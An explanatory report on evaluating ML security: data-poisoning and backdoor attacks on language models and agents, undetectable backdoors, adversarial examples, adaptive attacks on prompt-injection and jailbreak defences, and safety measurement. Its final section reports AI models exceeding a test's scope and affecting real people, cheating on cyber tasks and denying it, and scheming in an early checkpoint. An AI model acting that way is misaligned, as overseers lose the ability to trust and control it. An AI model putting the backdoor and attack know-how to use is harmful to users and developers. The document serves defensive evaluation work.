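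Fine-tuning experiments gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. The attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents is well supported for this behaviour and these model sizes. But gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and the study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the gibberish result doesn't prove 250 documents could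 install a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training pipeline. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line.

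A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Allowing 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that many people use, but it gives much higher numbers than a single attempt would. A score of 92.7% could correspond to a success rate per attempt as low as 8%.

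Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants and on later training. The experiment can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned documents, because every model trained on the same amount of data.

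Sometimes neither measure predicts success. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all were.

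Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model link the odd behaviour to the name Michael rather than to the task. If every example mentions Michael, both the name and the task predict the behaviour, and training favours the task. When clean examples of the same task are added, only the name predicts it. Clean data also strengthened a backdoor in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

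This may also explain why clean data made so little difference in the earlier fine-tuning tests. Souly and colleagues always included as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, so their data already contained the contrast. A hospital that tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could find no backdoor, then activate one by adding its own clean records.

General damage follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

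Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *ε* is the poisoning rate (unrelated to the *ε* of differential privacy) and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. Standard smooth models of training predict *a* = 2, so that doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. A developer therefore can't safely use the damage to a small model to predict the damage to a large one.

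### How common benchmarks changed the picture

Before language models became the main concern, most poisoning research used image classifiers, and many published attacks looked very strong. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that those results depended on the test conditions. They first reproduced four attacks in setups close to the originals, then ran them in a common benchmark on CIFAR-10 photographs. The benchmark used standard training methods, chose target images at random, limited how much the attacker could alter each image and let them poison 1% of the data.

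| Attack | Setup close to the original | Fine-tuning, attacker knows the model | Fine-tuning, attacker doesn't know the model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision (targeted) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope (targeted) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Ordinary experimental choices made much of the difference. Switching to the usual optimiser and randomly flipping and cropping the training images cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 19%. Feature Collision worked only 7% of the time on horizontally flipped target images, which suggests it would rarely work on a real object seen from different angles. Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied dataset size while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%, and found no consistent trend across attacks. Five years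 before the 250-document study, they concluded that the rate alone was not a useful basis for comparison.

The benchmark didn't show that poisoning was harmless, because two newer attacks did much better. Bullseye Polytope reached 85% when the attacker knew the model, and Witches' Brew reached 26% against training from scratch. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) adds that stronger adaptive attacks may emerge later.

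*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to defences. The expanded benchmark covers 20 attacks, 32 defences, 5 poisoning rates, 4 model designs and 4 datasets, and tests 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations. Some of the attacks only alter data, while others assume that the attacker also controls training. A hospital that trains its own models would care mainly about the first kind. Wu and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks quickly defeat new defences, and a benchmark of existing attacks can't anticipate adaptive ones.

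### Filtering the data

Filtering is meant to remove poisoned records before training. Testers usually plant known poison and measure what share the filter catches and how much clean data it discards. The share it must catch depends on how many records the attack needs. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker plants 5,000, a filter that catches 95% still leaves 250.

False alarms are also a problem, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion clean documents would discard a million of them to find a few thousand poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues' strongest poison was ordinary technical prose, with no special format for a filter to detect. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, each poisoned record was just a list of numbers, so a reviewer looking for German text would have found none.

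### A certificate from majority voting

A certified defence proves that an attacker has to change more than some number of training records to change a particular prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this with a vote:

1. The hospital divides its records into, say, 50 groups, using a rule that depends only on each record's own contents.
2. It trains a separate model on each group. The training has to be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model.
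3. For each new scan, the 50 models vote.

Suppose 34 models vote "tumour" and 16 vote "no tumour". Inserting or deleting one training record changes only one group, so it can switch at most one vote. Each switched vote cuts the lead of 18 by 2. After eight changes, "tumour" still wins by at least 26 to 24. A ninth could produce a tie. In general, the prediction is safe against

*ρ* = ⌊(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> − *t*)/2⌋

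changes, where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here *ρ* is 8 or 9, depending on the tie rule. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a certificate of 8 covers four altered records.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker designs the poison. It also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. A mark that covers the tumour would break that assumption.

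Levine and Feizi report the number of changes at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models voting | Accuracy on clean data | Changes tolerated for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
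| CIFAR-10, photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

More voters allow a larger possible lead, but each one trains on less data. On the photographs, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit. Nine changes among 50,000 images is a very small budget, and 70% accuracy would be unacceptable for most medical uses.

The results improve a lot if the attacker can only change labels, because each model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models tolerated 392 wrong labels with 89% accuracy. This version might suit a hospital that trusts its scans but not its diagnosis codes.

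*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the voters use the most data-efficient learning method available. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

The method is also hard to apply to language models. It can guarantee protection against at most half as many inserted documents as there are voting models, so protecting against 250 documents would take at least 500 models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text. It argues that the useful guarantee for text is that an attacker can't cause a specific harmful change, since harmless changes of wording don't matter.

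### Scanning and testing a finished model

A hospital that downloads a model can't filter the training data or divide it into groups, but it can scan the model for signs of a backdoor. Researchers test scanners on models with known backdoors.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a scan of a public test model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The scan ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases would give an investigator a useful lead, but not the exact trigger.

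Finding where a model detects a backdoor trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch language after a known trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off features that looked like good detectors rarely stopped the behaviour.

Ordinary testing is even less informative. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After the later training, none of the poisoned models produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. As in a privacy audit, if a model handled 1,000 typical prompts without a failure, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts was below about 0.3%. But the attacker doesn't use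 typical prompts, so this limit doesn't apply to the attack's success rate.

Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> sequences of five tokens, and a tester who checked a billion per second would need about ten billion years. A scanner can shorten the search by using the model's weights, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

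### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can evade every efficient scanner. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to make the classifier give whatever answer the company wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

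They proved two kinds of result, which depend on different assumptions:

- If the client can only query the model, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. In effect, the model checks each input for a hidden valid signature. As long as nobody can forge signatures, the client can't find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ. Seeing some altered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones.
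- If the client can inspect the weights and the training data, the company can still hide a backdoor in certain simple models. It runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, it assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data, known as the planted clique problem, is hard.

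Most cryptographers consider these assumptions plausible, but nobody has proved them. The result for inspected weights doesn't cover the large networks that hospitals would use, but it shows that if the assumptions hold, no scanner can be guaranteed to work on every kind of model.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. The company could prove that it ran the training correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a client who also relies on the company to design the training. The client could train the model further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. The client could also add random noise to every input, but this works only if the noise is large compared with the attacker's alteration, and it may make the model useless. Trusted hardware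 might provide a version of the first option that needs less computation, if the attested program drew its random numbers from a source the company couldn't influence.

The theorem concerns attackers who control training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only supply poisoned examples has less power. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of those examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from the examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

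In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Getting those examples is usually the hard part, and Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A hospital that trains on data it doesn't fully trust could therefore work out the trigger rule after an incident, if it had kept enough of the triggering inputs. If it bought the finished model from a dishonest supplier, even those records might not be enough.

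## Robustness to hostile inputs and the need for adaptive attacks

An attacker can make a model fail by altering its inputs, without changing the training data or the weights. Biggio and colleagues describe how, in 2006, spammers moved their text into images to get past filters that read only text. Filter designers added software that could read text in images, and the spammers responded by adding visual noise that confused it. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore still fail against a new attack designed to defeat it.

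### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier *f* gives a scan *x* its correct label *y*. The attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. (This *ε* is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) Researchers usually measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1.

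Such small changes can matter because there are many of them. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each change lowers the model's score for "tumour" by 0.001, together they lower it by about 3. To find these changes, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the image instead of the weights. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the error and trims the total change to keep it within the budget.

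Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is generally infeasible. Robust accuracy counts the attacker's failures, so an attack gives an upper bound on it and a proof gives a lower bound, the reverse of the bounds on risk. If the hospital's model misreads 5 of 100 unaltered scans and an attack makes it misread 30 more, its robust accuracy is at most 65%.

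### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the weights *θ* that minimise the average loss on the training records. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each record:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[ max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where E is the average over training records. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. In practice the training program alternates between them. It runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images with their correct labels. If PGD takes ten steps per image, each update needs about 11 times the usual computation. PGD only approximates the true maximum, so the finished model comes with no guarantee.

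Adversarial training has held up for years. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it remains robust in tests but scales poorly to large models, and its robustness doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all for ℓ<sub>∞</sub> budgets. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss fell to 14.0 points, while the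 CIFAR-10 figure barely changed. To protect against a possible attack, a hospital would have to accept several more wrong answers per hundred ordinary patients.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to 0% for four and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences both used forms of adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack.

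Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. The attacker can instead run the model with the rounding but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which makes the gradient slightly wrong but good enough for the attack. If a defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

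Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of the problem:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that only queries the model does better than one that uses its weights.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

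Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still appear strong because its gradients are obfuscated.

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to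 their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' failed ones.

Designers have little incentive to break their own defences, which may partly explain this pattern. Aerni and colleagues found the same problem when they re-tested privacy defences with adapted membership inference attacks.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a program meant to make a decent robustness test available to everyone. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth only queries the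 model. The tester has no settings to tune, so she can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. The earlier figures were too high partly because PGD stalls when a model is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. For one CIFAR-10 model, dividing the output scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of the model's decisions, was enough to make PGD work. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

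RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, is the closest the field has to a shared standard. Several conditions made it possible. Every attacker works under the same norm and budget, for example ℓ<sub>∞</sub> changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. The weights are open, so anyone can run the same white-box attacks and check the result. Success is easy to judge because the predicted label is either right or wrong.

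Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also excluded from RobustBench models whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices when classifying, or that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Defences of these kinds often block standard attacks without making the model more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. According to RobustBench's website, such adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition", but the leaderboard still accepts them from outside researchers and shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

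In July 2026 Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 budget classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attack. The leading entry in 2021 reached 66.6% under attack, and the better of the two adversarial training methods in the 2018 re-test reached 47% at almost the same budget. This is real progress, but the top model still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, on a task where the best ordinary models are 99.5% accurate on unaltered images. The newest models in this category date from 2024, so researchers may have largely moved on to other problems.

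A good RobustBench score would only partly reassure a hospital. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe robustness to small input changes as necessary but not sufficient. A real attacker might instead rotate a scan or paste something onto it. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, goes further and calls common robustness metrics poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks.

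### Why one budget isn't enough

A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against the strength of the attack. The hypothetical figures below show the measured robust accuracy of three scan classifiers as the attacker's budget grows.

| Budget (brightness levels out of 255) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 52% | 70% | 85% |
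| 8 | 9% | 48% | 85% |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

Testing only at a budget of 2 would make models A and B look equally robust and would put model C first. The full curve shows that A's accuracy collapses under slightly stronger attacks, while B's declines slowly. It also shows that the test of C is flawed. An attacker with a budget of 64 levels could turn most scans into a grey blur, so no classifier should still get 85% right. Obfuscated gradients probably kept the attack on C from working properly, so C's true robustness is unknown.

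True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, that also indicates a faulty attack.

The score at a single budget also depends on which attack the tester used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet models with both PGD and AutoAttack. One model scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the ranking reversed. The test used 1,000 images, so the AutoAttack scores differ by only seven images, which may not mean much. But PGD overestimated the first model's robustness by at least 6 points and the second's by at least 2.9, a large enough discrepancy to reverse a close ranking.

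### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness for individual inputs. It resembles the voting defence against poisoning, except that the voters are noisy copies of one scan instead of separate models:

1. The hospital makes, say, 1,000 copies of the scan and adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value.
2. The model classifies each copy, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.
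3. The hospital uses the counts to calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. If 920 of the 1,000 copies come out as "tumour", it can be 95% confident that the probability is at least 90%.

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, if *p* is above 50%, no change with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> size below

*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *p* = 90% it is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

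The proof works because an attacker who moves the scan by a distance *r* also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of "tumour" answers can't drop suddenly. In the worst case it falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − *r*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. At *r* = 0.5, at least 61% of the answers are still "tumour". At *r* = 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so the most common answer could change.

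This holds against every attack, including adaptive ones, but 0.64 is a small radius. Spread evenly over a colour photograph, it allows a change of about 3 brightness levels per value at 32 by 32 pixels and less than half a level at 224 by 224. To cover every change of up to 8 levels per value on the smaller photograph, the hospital would need a radius of about 1.74. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the lower bound on *p* would be 99.7% and the radius only 1.37.

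Doubling the noise doubles the radius for the same *p*, but the model must then recognise much noisier scans, so *p* usually falls. The hospital would also have to run the model 1,000 times for every patient. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences couldn't yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training against large changes on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

### Language models have no agreed budget

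Few of the conditions behind RobustBench hold for language models. Changing a scan by a few brightness levels leaves the diagnosis the same, but text has no comparable measure of a harmless change. Deleting "no" from "no sign of cancer" reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may preserve it. Someone attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to stay close to any original prompt. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, and may control an entire web page.

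Researchers therefore tend to limit the attacker's effort, but measure it in different units. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows up to 10 rounds of queries. *RATION* (2026), which tests a system that controls what AI agents may access, allows up to 200 runs of the agent per task. *Claudini* (2026) fixes the number of arithmetic operations, at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> per attack in one experiment. Converting between these budgets requires knowing the size of the models and the length of the tasks.

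The tests of success differ too. In one *Claudini* experiment, the attack succeeds if the model outputs a particular word. *RATION* uses a judging program supplied with the benchmark. In the web agent tests, the attack succeeds if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action before the defence raises an alarm. Jailbreaks are harder to score, because a model may agree to a harmful request and then give useless instructions, and two judges may disagree about whether that counts as a success.

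The harm a defence does to legitimate uses is also harder to measure in a language model than in a scan classifier, which has one task and one accuracy figure. A language model has thousands of uses, and a defence might spoil some of them without affecting the usual benchmarks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations of agent security omit the false positive rate. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

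Many leading models are available only through interfaces that the provider can update at any time, often without announcing it. A tester who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different model.

### The same failures with newer defences

The survey also found that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such evaluations can be badly misleading. They re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using well-resourced attackers who adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported success rates near zero.

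The attackers had large budgets, so these results don't show what a casual attacker could achieve, and a hospital might still find some of the defences useful against crude attempts. But the results repeat those of 2018 and 2020 even though the models and defences had changed almost completely, which suggests that the main problem lies in how researchers test defences.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

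Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could do this analysis and break defences for image classifiers. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences from a teaching course, but only 37% of those in real research code. The best single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the research defences.

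The benchmark has 24 teaching defences and 51 real ones. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its normal level. In an earlier round of tests by Carlini and colleagues, one agent got the model running in a usable form for 31 of the 51 real defences, obtained gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. No agent in that round broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library.

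Many of the failures were therefore caused by old or messy code and are little evidence of how strong the defences are. People struggled with the code too. Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had published their code. The 37% figure is also probably out of date, because coding agents have improved a lot since early 2025. Even then, the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

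*Claudini* instead used agents to write better general-purpose attack programs for language models. The agents started with 33 existing attacks and repeatedly proposed a new one, tested it and studied the result. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the best new attack succeeded on 32 of 40 test requests, compared with 19 for the best existing attack. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, it succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. These attacks need access to the model's weights, so the figures don't apply directly to models that attackers can reach only through an interface.

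The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. This may not matter much for testing defences, because Tramèr and colleagues had broken all thirteen defences they tested with well-known tools. An agent that tries many combinations of such tools could therefore catch many of the mistakes that designers miss. *Claudini* proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

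*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive prompt injection against AI agents. The table compares its success rate with the best rate among four earlier adaptive attacks, all given the same number of attempts.

| Defence | Best earlier attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

DataFilter looked almost as good as Progent and much better than PIGuard against the earlier attacks, but it came last of the three against AutoDojo. Progent's low figure could mean that it is a strong defence or that AutoDojo is poor at attacking it, and only testing with further attacks can show which. An earlier attack also did better than AutoDojo against a defence called DRIFT.

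Automation could make adaptive testing more uniform, because laboratories could give the same agent the same starting library and computing budget. The agent would still tailor its attack to each defence, but it would follow the same procedure to find it. But the results would depend heavily on the agent, and agents change every few months. A hospital comparing a defence tested in 2025 with one tested in 2026 would need somebody to run the newer agent on both.

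## Safe behaviour and whether it survives further training

A model can do well on every test of leakage, poisoning and robustness and still behave harmfully, so safety needs its own measurements. Safety measurements apply only to the version tested, and developers keep changing models. If a hospital buys a well-tested model and fine-tunes it on its own notes, the supplier's test results don't cover the fine-tuned model.

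### What testers count

Most safety tests report one of these rates:

- The harmful completion rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.
- The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- The harmful action rate is the share of simulated tasks in which a model that can use tools does something harmful, such as deleting records it had no permission to touch.

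The rate of harmful answers means little without the rate of refusals on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Such a model would also refuse a pharmacist who needs to know how much paracetamol is fatal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports separate tests of harmful requests, harmless requests and longer conversations.

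Those two products have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a score may apply to the weights alone or to the weights plus the filters. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, also affects behaviour. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. A hospital that used the model through a programming interface would write its own system prompt, so the problem might remain there.

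Harmful actions are harder to count than harmful answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the filters against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

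For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is a share of individual outputs, most of which were presumably routine, whereas the earlier figure is a share of whole runs of a difficult task. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the newer model is thousands of times safer. A hospital would need the rate for tasks like its own.

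Observing a model's behaviour is more reliable than asking the model what it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in another AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

### How graders and prompts change the score

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually grades them. If the true rate of harmful answers is *r*, and the grader catches a share *s* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

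*m* = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A model with a true rate of 1% would score 2.9%, and a model with a true rate of 0.2% would score 2.2%. The first model gives harmful answers five times as often, but its score is only about a third higher. Evaluators can estimate *s* and *f* by checking a sample of the grades by hand, then use those estimates to correct the scores.

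*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) showed that many graders also gave credit for any answer that wasn't a refusal, however useless. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When Souly's team tried the method, the model responded, but with useless instructions.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of grader. No complete list of harmful requests exists to sample from, so each test covers only the requests its designers thought of. Models can easily refuse a blunt request, but may respond differently when it is spread over several turns or placed inside a plausible work task. A model that gives no harmful responses to a public list of prompts may have been trained on that list.

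### A result belongs to one checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Further training changes the weights, so earlier test results may not apply to the new checkpoint. In the *System Card*, Anthropic states that its results come from the final checkpoints unless it says otherwise.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying the model. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it and said it believed the final version would have done better, but Apollo never tested that version. No result from the early checkpoint, good or bad, could therefore settle whether the released model was safe.

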